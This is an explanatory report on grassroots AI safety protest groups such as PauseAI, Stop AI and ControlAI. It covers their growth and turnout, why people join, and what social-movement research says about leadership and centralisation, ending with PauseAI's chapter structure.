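# How grassroots AI safety movements organise: coherence, membership, capture and policy influence

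## Which groups make up the grassroots AI safety movement, and what does movement research study?

The grassroots AI safety movement is a loose set of campaign groups, most of them run by volunteers, that want governments and companies to pause, slow or regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape in 2023, and in November 2026 it drew about a thousand people to protest in London. Many members joined because they feared existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others joined because they were worried about jobs, surveillance, children's safety or data centres being built near their homes.

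People had worried about advanced AI for years before that, but they mostly acted on it by taking safety jobs at AI companies, advising governments or writing papers for think tanks. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest, found in 2025 that most advocacy was still "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The street groups set out to get the public involved.

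Sociologists distinguish a social movement from the organisations inside it. A social movement is a network of people and groups who share a cause and an identity, and who sustain a joint effort to change society, largely from outside the institutions that could make the change. A social movement organisation, such as PauseAI, is a named group with its own members, money or staff that works for the movement's aims. The AI safety movement is larger and has less clear boundaries, and it also includes PauseAI's rivals and people who attend one march but never join a group. This distinction is useful because an organisation can collapse while its movement grows, and the best-funded organisation can continue for decades after its movement starts to fade.

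### The main groups

PauseAI is the oldest of the street groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group wants to pause the development of more capable general AI systems, and its members hope an international treaty will require this. The idea came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in March 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as the newsletter discloses.) PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, trains volunteers and encourages them to meet their elected representatives. It has about a dozen national chapters, including those in Nigeria, Serbia and Canada.

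PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and its demand for a pause but runs its own campaigns. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, used to work in animal welfare. The group welcomes people with any worry about AI, provided they support a pause. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it must at all costs avoid a partisan split like the one over climate policy in the United States.

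Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them break the law. Stop AI uses civil disobedience to campaign against superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability. In February 2025, three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, were arrested after blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Stop the AI Race has a narrower target. It asks the heads of the leading AI companies to promise publicly to pause frontier development, the building of the most advanced models, if every other laboratory does the same. The group notes on its event page that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Michaël Trazzi, one of the organisers, had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. A one-day PauseAI protest had frustrated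 him, and he told the publication Transformer that pressure on a company comes from "actually being annoying".

ControlAI works differently from these groups. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI start-up, in 2023, and Transformer calls it the most professionalised of the activist groups. It lobbies and buys advertising, which once included a blimp flown over an international AI summit, but it holds no demonstrations. Its best-known result is a statement on extinction risk that members of both houses of the British Parliament have signed.

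Two American groups that started in 2026 combine paid organisers with volunteers. One is Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January and handed to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, in August. Its long-term aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and its nearer aim is to get the winner of the 2028 presidential election to act early in 2029. Its 501(c)(3) charity pays for public education, volunteer training and chapters, and its separate 501(c)(4) organisation pays for work aimed at candidates, which American tax law bars charities from funding. Staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams.

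The other newcomer is Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August 2026 by climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On its website, Irreplaceable asks for "a say" (public control over where AI gets used), "a stake" (an economy that does not serve AI companies alone) and "a slowdown" (a bar on systems that pose existential risks). Only the last demand overlaps with PauseAI's.

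Pull the Plug UK, which had formed by February 2026, is even further removed from the movement's origins. Its members describe themselves as "a small group of ordinary people" in Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*. They object to misinformation, copyright theft, surveillance and the environmental cost of data centres, and want democratic oversight and regulation. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* says the campaign opposes the unregulated use of AI by governments and corporations, not AI itself. The group organises marches, local meetings and public assemblies.

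A grassroots group here means one that relies mainly on volunteers and local supporters. PauseAI and its chapters, Stop AI, Stop the AI Race and Pull the Plug all qualify, though PauseAI also has a chief executive and a small central team. ControlAI shares their cause but is a professional campaign. Humans in Control and Irreplaceable are harder to classify because each began with experienced organisers who then looked for supporters. Humans in Control reports that people have been willing to take part, but that it is too early to know whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that run without close direction from staff.

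People in the movement disagree about where its boundaries lie. When the newsletter Transformer published its guide in November 2025, readers from PauseAI objected that it made them sound hostile to technology. One explained that the group was "anti-AGI", meaning opposed to artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most mental work as well as people can. Transformer amended the piece. Three months later, PauseAI's British chapter organised a march with Pull the Plug, which mostly objects to AI that already exists.

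### Growth since 2023

PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. Its first protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind the same year, drew two people, the organiser and Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, who described it in Foot (2026), *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Over the next two years, the protests grew more in geographic reach than in size. PauseAI coordinated demonstrations in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the Paris summit in February 2025. In June 2025 it held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside DeepMind's London office, which drew a few dozen people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

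On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Estimates of the turnout varied widely, which is a reason to be cautious about figures for other marches. Transformer estimated 300 people at the peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. PauseAI (2026) said more than 300 in a press release, and PauseAI UK settled on around 300 in a later review. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". Charles Tilly, a historian of protest, argued that movements win attention by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, so organisers always have a reason to count generously. PauseAI deserves some credit for giving figures close to the Transformer reporter's.

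The same caution applies to turnout figures in San Francisco, where Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters to those of OpenAI and xAI three weeks after the London march. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported "dozens" of protesters for a local television station. The event page lists 189 people as having gone, based on online registration. According to Futurism, Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which could be true with either figure.

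In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, as IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported. News of AI agents hacking into companies had broken at about the same time. Foot wrote that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, but gave no source for the number. Miller described the chapter's history as three years of steady growth followed by a single week in which everything changed.

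Two months later PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street. About a thousand people came, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives the same figure and adds that PauseAI considered the rally its largest. Neither article gives a source for the count, so it may well be the organisers' own estimate. On 5 December Pull the Plug led another march over much the same route, this time with Extinction Rebellion. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, put the crowd in the hundreds. This modest figure is easier to believe because Murden was writing for *Socialist Worker*, a party newspaper with good reason to support the march.

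Attendance at the London protests grew from two people to a few dozen, then 300, then perhaps 1,000. The American counts show no comparable growth. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people attended that rally, held outside a technology conference in the same week as the British surge. On 20 October Irreplaceable held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses, and KQED again found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. If the other sites drew as many, some 1,200 people took part that day, roughly as many as in the largest London march. That is a guess from a single site, and San Francisco may not be typical.

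| Group | Began | Demand | Main tactics | Who does the work | Latest sign of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Treaty to pause the most powerful general AI | Lawful protest, meetings with politicians | Volunteers, small central team | About 1,000 at the British chapter's march, November 2026, per CiudadCCS |
| PauseAI US | By 2024 | The same pause | Lawful protest, bipartisan campaigning | Volunteers, some officers | Protests "often very small" in 2024, per Transformer |
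| Stop AI | 2024 | No superintelligence | Blockades, hunger strike | Volunteers | Three arrests at one blockade, February 2025, per Transformer |
| Stop the AI Race | By March 2026 | Company heads promise a conditional pause | Marches on company offices | Volunteers | About two dozen, September 2026, per Torrez |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Lawmakers acknowledge extinction risk | Lobbying, advertising | Professionals | Holds no demonstrations |
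| Humans in Control | January 2026 | Verifiable agreement not to build uncontrollable AI | Talks, chapters, pressure on candidates | Paid staff who train volunteers | Presentations in several states |
| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | A say, a stake, a slowdown | Walkouts, push for federal law | Seasoned organisers, local supporters | Rallies in 50 cities and campuses, October 2026, per KQED |
| Pull the Plug UK | By February 2026 | Democratic control and regulation of AI | Marches, assemblies | Volunteers | Hundreds, December 2026, per Murden |

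### Why join at all?

If the September sign-up figure of tens of thousands is right, at least 20,000 people had signed up. Even if all thousand November marchers were among them, at least nineteen in twenty of those who signed up did not march.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson pointed out that when a group wins something that benefits everybody, people who did nothing to help also benefit. For example, a treaty that halts dangerous AI protects people who never campaigned for it as well as those who did. Someone who gains from a group's success without contributing to it is called a free rider, and from a purely selfish point of view, free riding is the better choice.

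Suppose a campaign's success is worth B to one person, and helping means giving up something worth C to her. The campaign succeeds with probability q if she stays at home and q + p if she helps, so p is the difference her effort makes. Staying at home is worth q × B to her, and helping is worth (q + p) × B − C. She should therefore help only if p × B > C, regardless of how likely the campaign is to succeed overall.

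In an invented example, a volunteer gives a pause campaign five hours a week for forty weeks and values her time at £15 an hour, so C is £3,000. She believes a pause would cut her own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by five percentage points. If she values her life at £2 million, B is £100,000. A thousand equally useful volunteers together raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point, so her share, p, is one in 100,000. Her expected benefit, p × B, is therefore £1, compared with a cost of £3,000.

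Even if the thousand volunteers turn an impossible pause into a certain one, and she will certainly die without it, p is one in a thousand and B is the full £2 million. That makes p × B £2,000, so she should still stay at home.

Yet people join, and the simplest reason is that few of them think only of themselves. In the first set of numbers, each of the other 70 million or so people in Britain stands to gain £100,000, just as the volunteer does. To justify a £3,000 cost at odds of one in 100,000, the total benefit she cares about must exceed £300 million, or a little over £4 a head. She therefore needs only very mild altruism, valuing a stranger's £100,000 gain at about £4. The more people a cause would benefit, the less she has to care about each of them to justify joining, and a campaign against human extinction is an extreme case.

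Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a real case with a much larger C. Laiba Rehman was studying astrophysics at the University of Leicester and hoped to become a professor. She came to believe that AI could cause human extinction within about two years, put her degree on hold and now volunteers for PauseAI. "I love everyone and I don't want the world to end," she told the magazine. For someone with her beliefs, the sum above clearly favours volunteering.

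Altruism can't be the whole explanation, however, because it predicts that nearly everyone who accepts the premises would take part, and very few do. Smaller things that change p or C for particular people explain the rest, and organisers work on these constantly. Some rewards, which Olson called selective incentives, go only to those who turn up. Before its December march, Pull The Plug held an evening of placard-making with food provided. It also offered coach seats at whatever price people could pay, which lowers C directly. Friendship works in the same way, since a volunteer whose team leader expects her on Thursday finds it harder to stay away. Humans in Control uses its team structure to build ties of this kind.

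Small numbers also help. Olson thought small groups were far better than large ones at getting members to contribute, because each person's share of the result is visible. Miller doubled the size of the protest outside DeepMind in 2023 by joining it, which no one person could do in November 2026. Trazzi's hunger strike can be read as another way to address the problem, since he accepted a very high C in exchange for a much higher p than any ordinary marcher could expect.

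Temperament may matter more in this movement than in most. Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests stay small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, the people with the strongest beliefs about B also face an unusually high C. In that case, a campaign that recruits only among them will stay small even if the news becomes more alarming.

### How researchers study movements

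Most knowledge about movements comes from case histories, in which a researcher reconstructs one campaign from its papers, press coverage and interviews. A good case history shows step by step how events unfolded, including who talked to whom and what information ministers had, but it cannot show what would have happened without the campaign.

Larger samples partly fix this. A researcher lists the protest groups active in a country over some period, picks a set of them, and records each one's size, structure, tactics and results. This can reveal patterns that no single history could, such as whether centralised groups win more often. But these patterns are only correlations, and groups may centralise because they are already winning and can afford a head office.

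Researchers can study a movement's effects through natural experiments, which use chance variation they don't control. In the classic example, rain reduces turnout at some rallies but not others for reasons unrelated to local politics, so a later difference in votes between wet and dry towns probably comes from the rallies. In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen people different messages or images of a protest and then ask for their opinions. This cleanly measures the effect on what people say, but only immediately afterwards. A field experiment randomises something in the real world, such as which supporters receive a personal invitation or which legislators hear from constituents. Field experiments are the most convincing of these methods for the questions they can address, but researchers can't randomise whether a country has a movement.

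All of these methods are limited because failed groups leave few records. Miller has taken encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which he called "very successful, very quickly". Transformer noted that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the Act of 1807, and that slavery itself lasted roughly three more decades. The larger problem with the example is that historians know the abolitionists in detail because they won. A committee that gave up after four meetings left no records. Researchers also build many of their samples from newspapers, which seldom cover a protest of two people. A London weekly recorded PauseAI UK's first protest because its second participant was running the organisation three years later. Had the chapter folded in 2024, a historian would be unlikely to find any trace of it. Samples of known groups therefore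 tend to overstate how often protest works and how long groups last.

The other limit is that little research appears to have measured the AI safety groups directly, and most information about them comes from journalists and the groups themselves. The nearest academic precedent, *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), instead examined campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers between 2013 and 2019. It noted that even then much of the discussion had taken place in the press and in informal reports. Its leading example of employee organising was Google, where some 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract.

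Belfield attributed such successes to a coherent shared culture and to the scarcity of AI talent, which gave employees bargaining power. PauseAI's volunteers may have a shared culture, but they lack that bargaining power because Google doesn't depend on their labour. In that respect they are more like climate marchers than like the engineers who wrote to Google, so studies of ordinary citizens' movements are probably the better guide.

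## Do movements work better with formal leadership or without it?

Activists have argued for more than a century about how citizens' movements should be led. Some hold that a movement needs elected officers, written rules and a head office to get anything done. Others reply that officers and offices turn a movement into a bureaucracy whose leaders care most about keeping their posts. AI safety groups are young enough to choose how they are led. PauseAI has chosen a federation of self-governing chapters that accept common rules and a common name.

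### Michels and the iron law of oligarchy

The classic case against formal leadership comes from Robert Michels, a sociologist and active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. The party was the world's first socialist party to reach a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In his book *Political Parties* (1911), reprinted in part as *Oligarchy*, Michels asked why so few people held power in a party that existed to spread power. He attributed this more to organisation itself than to individual ambition.

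He begins by arguing that a large party has to appoint delegates, because a thousand people can barely debate a decision together and ten thousand can't. At first the members control these delegates closely. In the early Italian farm workers' leagues, a leader needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and written authorisation signed by every member to open wage talks. Some early English trade unions chose delegates by lot or let members take turns.

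As the work gets harder, members stop relying on luck and look for people who are good at negotiating, reading the law and speaking in public. Soon the party is training and paying such people. Michels described a school for officials that opened in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 got jobs in it right after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual work.

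Michels thought that being indispensable was a leader's main source of power. Full-time officials know things that ordinary members don't, so members can no longer check their decisions and settle for summary reports. After some years an official treats the post as his own property, and he can win arguments by threatening to resign because nobody else knows how to do the job. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed changing its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to quit, and the association expelled the member. Michels added that most members are delighted to find someone else willing to do the work.

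Finally, the leaders unite to protect their positions. In some German towns they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses. They also come to depend on the organisation for their living, which makes them reluctant to risk it, so even a revolutionary party becomes conservative. Michels concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," a claim now known as the iron law of oligarchy.

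Michels's argument has held up well as an account of a tendency. Jacobin accepts that professional functionaries still tend to dominate large parties, and Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill found a similar drift in wikis a century later. But the argument is much less convincing as a law. Michels drew mainly on one party and its neighbours, and picked examples that suited him. He also read contrary evidence as support. He saw oligarchy both when leaders gave way to their members and when they stood firm, so nothing a leader did could disprove it. When leaders gave way, he called it a manoeuvre to keep younger rivals out. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with the rank and file over a general strike, and voters re-elected 21 of them. Michels saw leaders forcing their followers to submit, though the voters may simply have agreed with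 the deputies.

Most AI safety groups have few paid jobs to offer, so the career ladder Michels described hardly exists in them yet. His point about expertise may apply sooner, because few volunteers can explain how a treaty would limit the computing power used to train AI models, and anyone who can is hard to replace, even in a chapter of twenty.

### Freeman and the leaderless group

Michels thought a group could avoid professional leaders if it stayed loose enough, and gave the anarchists as his example. Jo Freeman came to think that such a group still gets leaders, but of another kind. She was active in the American women's liberation movement, whose small discussion groups took pride in having no leaders and no structure. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that every group that meets for any length of time develops a structure, and that its members can only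 choose whether to make that structure formal.

Jo Freeman wrote in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness" that a group without formal rules is usually run by a set of friends. They talk between meetings, listen to one another more attentively than to other people, and have often decided a question before anyone else hears of it. They may do this unintentionally. A newcomer gets in by befriending one of them, which takes so many evenings that a woman with a full-time job rarely manages it. Acceptance depends on the qualities the friends look for in a friend. In many cities in the early days of the women's liberation movement, those included being married to a man in the New Left, partly because these men had access to mailing lists and printing presses.

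The group never gave these friends their power, so it can't take it back. Freeman saw the same problem with publicity. Journalists want someone to quote, so if a movement won't choose a spokeswoman, the press will. Other members resent and attack her but can't dismiss her, and she either leaves or stops listening to them.

Freeman agreed that unstructured groups sometimes work. Those that do almost always have a narrow task such as running a conference, members with similar backgrounds, constant communication and enough shared skills that nobody is indispensable. She put the size limit at about five people, or ten to fifteen if they divide into overlapping teams. The limit is so low because a group of n people contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might need to talk, which is 10 pairs for five people, 105 for fifteen and 1,225 for fifty. A national campaign therefore needs officers, even though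 a handful of volunteers planning one protest can manage without them.

Her remedies are modest. The group should democratically choose people for specific tasks, and they should answer to the group. It should spread authority widely and rotate jobs, though not so fast that nobody learns to do them well. It should assign tasks by ability and interest, and offer apprenticeships to people who lack the skill. Everyone should get information as often as possible and have equal access to what the group needs, including equipment owned by a member's husband.

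Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974) that Freeman had maligned small leaderless groups, which feminists had adopted deliberately. Levine thought friendship kept people in a movement after conventional left-wing organisations had worn them out. Both writers argued only from experience. Freeman did not count how many groups failed or compare structured groups with unstructured ones. Still, her account can help members notice whose approval a decision in their own group needs before it takes effect.

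Freeman and Michels both thought that a few people would end up with most of the influence. Freeman thought that rules restrain those people, but Michels wrote that when a party passes laws to control its leaders, the laws weaken and the leaders keep their power.

Marshall Ganz's research on the United Farm Workers, the union that organised California's grape pickers, supports Freeman. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) summarises his finding that leaders make better strategic decisions when members can take part in regular, open meetings with real authority, and when some of the group's resources come from its members. Ganz also found that teams of leaders with varied backgrounds did better than one person deciding alone, which shows that a group can have formal leadership without a single boss. He had worked for the union for years and was explaining a victory, so his account calls for some caution.

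### Movements with many centres

The anthropologists Luther Gerlach and Virginia Hine were studying whole movements while Freeman was observing small groups. They found that most movements had a structure but were not centralised. Gerlach (2001), in *The Structure of Social Movements*, calls the usual form segmentary, polycentric and networked. Such a movement consists of many groups that split, merge and dissolve, with several leaders and no one in overall command. Friendships, shared members, travelling speakers, common reading and common opponents hold the groups together.

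Such a movement is hard to suppress because each group can survive without the others. If the authorities arrest one leader or break up one group, the rest carry on and new ones appear. In 2001, an FBI agent trying to find members of the Earth Liberation Front, a sabotage group, compared the job to grabbing Jell-O. Having many groups also protects a movement from exhaustion. When one group of Minnesota power line protesters lost hope in the 1970s, another took over.

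Tactics spread through the same links. Someone who belongs to two groups sees what worked in one and suggests it in the other. Groups are also free to disown another group's failure. When environmentalists called for an end to economic growth, many people feared for their livelihoods, so some groups began to argue for "sustainable development" instead. Groups also divide the work. In the late 1990s, Earth First! activists were using direct action to try to stop logging in a Minnesota forest, and asked the founder of another group, Earth Protector, to fight it in court.

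The drawback is that nobody can make a promise on the movement's behalf. Gerlach notes that the leaders of one protest can agree to end it but can't stop anyone else from starting another. If the heads of the big AI companies accepted the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race asks for, PauseAI would have no reason to stop marching, because it wants an international treaty.

Gerlach and Hine's sample, like most, probably leaves out networks that faded early, and Gerlach limits his claim to turbulent conditions. A few members of AI safety groups have been arrested for blockades, but the groups have faced nothing like a campaign of suppression, so the network form's best-known advantage, that it is hard to suppress, currently matters less to them.

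The segments of Gerlach's network also included centralised organisations, such as the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society, which had offices and national structures. A movement without a centre can therefore contain centralised groups, so Gerlach's findings do not count against Freeman's rules for a single group. Freeman accepted in her *Model for Analyzing the Strategic Options of Social Movement Organizations* (1979) that most movements are not under hierarchical control. But in her earlier essay she warned that only the structured organisations within a movement can run a national campaign, and that members of looser groups can join it or stay away but have no say in its priorities.

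### Gamson's 53 groups

William Gamson studied this question quantitatively in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew 53 groups at random from the hundreds that had challenged American institutions between 1800 and 1945, and recorded how each was organised, what it did and how it fared.

He measured success in two ways, which together give four possible outcomes. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained what the group wanted, during the campaign or after it.

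| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

A government would be co-opting PauseAI if it put the group on an advisory committee and changed nothing else, and pre-empting it if it signed a pause treaty while refusing to meet the group.

According to Fuller, 49 per cent of the groups won new advantages. Giugni (1998) reports in *Was It Worth the Effort?* that successful groups tended to be more centralised and more bureaucratic, and to have avoided splitting into factions. Gamson defined a bureaucratic group as one with a written constitution, a list of members and several levels of organisation. He thought these features kept a group ready to act, while a single centre of command helped its members act together. Factions probably do harm because they compete for the same resources and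 spend their time fighting each other. However, Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) argue in *Infighting and Insurrection* that infighting need not end in a split.

An earlier review, Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994), collects other sociologists' criticisms of Gamson's study. Trade unions made up a large share of the sample, and they may benefit from central control in ways that other groups don't. The 53 cases were not fully independent, since one group's victory could depend on what happened to another. Critics also questioned Gamson's indicators of success, which did not separate what a group gained from what people thought it had gained. And he mostly compared two variables at a time, so he could not tell how much of a centralised group's success came from its structure rather than from easier goals.

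The sample was also small. If the groups had divided evenly by both centralisation and bureaucracy, each of the four combinations would have held about thirteen groups. Changing two groups in one combination from failure to success would then have raised its success rate by about 15 percentage points.

Gamson published his data, so others could rerun the analysis with better methods. Steedly and Foley found that groups were more likely to succeed if they had allies, avoided factions, made limited demands, were willing to use sanctions and did not try to replace their opponent. Frey and colleagues also found that factions and attempts to replace the opponent hurt a group's chances. Giugni does not list centralisation or bureaucracy among the leading factors he reports from these two reanalyses. The evidence that factions harm groups is therefore stronger than the evidence that centralisation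 or bureaucracy helps them.

Jack Goldstone's reanalysis was much more damaging. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when a group succeeded. In his view, groups won when a national crisis shook the whole political system. Gamson disputed this, and the two continued to argue over method in print. Goldstone's point is at least a useful warning against crediting structure for everything that follows it. For example, PauseAI UK's sign-ups surged in September 2026 after alarming news about AI, and there is no sign that a change in the chapter's organisation caused the surge.

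### Does organising waste the chance to disrupt?

Goldstone thought structure made little difference. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that it could do movements real damage. They studied four American movements: those of unemployed people and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the later campaigns for civil rights and welfare rights. Poor people have little money and few allies in government, but they can refuse to work, pay rent or obey the law. Piven and Cloward concluded that the movements had made their gains through such disruption.

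Periods of mass defiance are short, and organisers tend to spend them signing up members and electing officers. Governments and employers want calm, so they offer the new organisation meetings, recognition and sometimes money. Its leaders don't want to lose these benefits, so they steer their followers towards quieter methods. Once the unrest fades, the benefits stop, and the organisers are left with an office and very few members. Piven and Cloward saw this happen in the welfare rights campaign, which they had helped to start.

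Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler answered in 1984 that organisations can also prepare and sustain disruption. A study of homeless people's groups by Daniel Cress and David Snow gives them some support. According to Fuller, the successful groups all had leadership, outside support and somewhere to meet. Disruption helped in some cities, but the tactics made no difference where a group had allies on the council and the city already had an agency for homelessness. Fishman and Everson also reject the idea that disruption is the only way to succeed, and stress movements' conversations with people in power.

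Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of the histories of thirteen organisations in the American pro-choice movement found that formal leadership had benefits and drawbacks. Unpaid activists had founded the movement and invented many of its tactics. Paid professionals rarely started anything new, but they brought formal procedures that kept organisations alive when public interest fell. Formal groups also found it easier to work in coalitions because they had staff with time for meetings. These groups did drift towards lobbying and other conventional methods, as Piven and Cloward would have expected, but informal groups often did not last long.

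In 2000, Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman studied whether conservative organisations can become radical again by comparing local trade unions in northern California. After decades as cautious bureaucracies, some had returned to strikes, street protest and recruiting new workers. The unions that changed had usually been through a political crisis that brought in new leaders, some of whom had learned to organise in other social movements. The national union had also pressed for change and supplied people and money, which helped to break the hold of entrenched local officials. Michels, by contrast, expected a strong centre to make an organisation more conservative. Voss and Sherman picked unions in which change was possible, so their study shows that oligarchy can be reversed but doesn't show how often this happens.

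Piven and Cloward's warning applies only weakly to groups like PauseAI, whose volunteers have no labour to withhold from AI companies. Lawful marches disrupt little, so volunteers lose little disruptive power by spending time on membership lists. The warning applies more to Stop AI's blockades, and would apply most to a strike by AI engineers.

### Movements that organise online

Most of this research predates social media. W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg argued in *The Logic of Connective Action* (2012) that large protests can form online with little or no help from formal organisations. In ordinary collective action, a group persuades people to adopt a shared identity and coordinates what they do. In connective action, people share a loose theme in their own words with their online contacts, and much of the coordination happens through those networks. For example, anyone could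 attach a personal story to the Occupy slogan "We are the 99 per cent" without joining an organisation.

Bennett and Segerberg distinguished two kinds of connective action. In one, established organisations stay in the background and provide the tools and a broad theme. In the other, the crowd largely organises itself, as Spain's *indignados* did in 2011 when they filled city squares and kept parties and unions at a distance. Connective action weakens Olson's free-rider problem, because posting takes little effort and many people enjoy expressing themselves. But the concept explains how crowds form much better than it explains what they can do next.

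Zeynep Tufekci took up that question in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), after years of observing protests in Turkey, Egypt, the United States and elsewhere. Before the internet, organisers needed months to gather a huge crowd. The planners of the 1963 March on Washington had to arrange buses, food, toilets and sound equipment, and settle disputes between rival leaders. By the end they had a team that could make decisions together. An online call can now fill a square in days, without the protesters first having to agree on anything.

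Movements without formal leadership struggle when the government waits them out or makes an offer. They have no trusted way to choose a new tactic, so they repeat the one that brought them together, which Tufekci calls a tactical freeze. During the 2013 occupation of Gezi Park in Istanbul, the protesters had no settled way to choose negotiators or decide whether to accept terms. Tufekci also thinks governments now read crowds differently. The size of a march used to show how much work its organisers could do, but a large crowd that takes little effort to assemble is weaker evidence that the movement could win an election or keep up a boycott.

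Her evidence is case studies, and leaders with formal organisations freeze too. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it is a reason to ask why so few of the people who reportedly signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September later marched.

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han studied how two national associations in the United States turn sign-ups into activists. One worked on health care and the other on the environment. She compared pairs of chapters in similar places, one with far more active members than the other, using interviews, surveys and observation to find out what they did differently. She also ran field experiments on how the associations approached their supporters.

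Han distinguishes mobilising from organising. A mobiliser tries to get as many people as possible to act, usually by making the action quick and easy. An organiser gives people harder work, places them in teams where others depend on them, and coaches them until they can lead. Han found that the most active chapters did both. Less active chapters relied on mobilising alone, or on a few experts who did everything themselves.

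Chapters were not assigned their methods at random, so unusually keen members may have made organising possible. Han also measured how active members were, not how much policy they changed. Her paired comparison is still more informative than a single case history. Humans in Control, whose staff train volunteers to lead their own teams, is trying something close to what her active chapters did.

### Which jobs need a centre?

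Movements most clearly need formal leadership when they bargain. Freeman, Gerlach and Tufekci studied very different protests, and each found that a movement with no authorised representatives has trouble speaking for itself or accepting an offer. A group that wants to negotiate has to decide beforehand who may speak for it and who must approve the terms. It can make those decisions only for its own members, so the wider movement will remain hard to bargain with.

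To change tactics and settle serious disputes, movements also need a procedure that members accept as final. Gamson's finding about factions held up in several reanalyses, and the protests Tufekci describes, which could not change tactics, show what can happen without such a procedure. A vote of delegates or an elected committee could decide instead of a single leader, and Ganz's work suggests that a committee would often choose better.

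Training is best shared between the national office and local chapters. The national office can pay for coaches and pass on what it has learned, as the unions in Voss and Sherman's study did, but members gain skills by running something locally. Record-keeping and work with coalition partners also benefit from paid staff, if Staggenborg's thirteen organisations are typical.

None of this research gives a good reason to centralise how a movement starts protests, finds new kinds of supporter or tests tactics. The networks Gerlach studied did all three without central direction, and the founders of the pro-choice groups Staggenborg studied invented tactics that professionals later took over. A chapter that needs head office's permission for each protest loses much of that freedom. If members can't remove the leaders at head office, Michels's problem returns, which is why Freeman wanted people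 with authority to answer to those who chose them.

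## How do AI safety groups divide power between the centre and local chapters?

PauseAI worked for two and a half years without much of a head office. In 2023 Joep Meindertsma opened a server on the chat platform Discord, recruited people online and held a weekly group call. Volunteers who wanted a group in their own country started one, often alone, by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. The groups that lasted set up their own weekly calls and Discord servers and grew into national chapters. Many groups relied on one or two people, and some closed when those people moved away or got busy, as PauseAI acknowledged in a June 2026 funding appeal.

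### From a Discord server to a paid executive team

PauseAI's central organisation, PauseAI Global, has legally been a Dutch foundation since 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*. At first, volunteers did most of its work in teams. Each team had a leader, a document describing its duties, a Discord channel and a shared folder. Someone from the onboarding team called each newcomer and asked them to join a team, help a local group or start one. To found a national group, a volunteer posted a plan on Discord and contacted a central "Oversight team", which could help with money and materials. PauseAI expected national groups to follow its strategy but adapt it to their countries.

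In September 2025 PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It announced funding from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs, including leading its British and French chapters. Its leadership group then had about twenty people, but attendance varied from meeting to meeting, so a decision could depend on who came that week.

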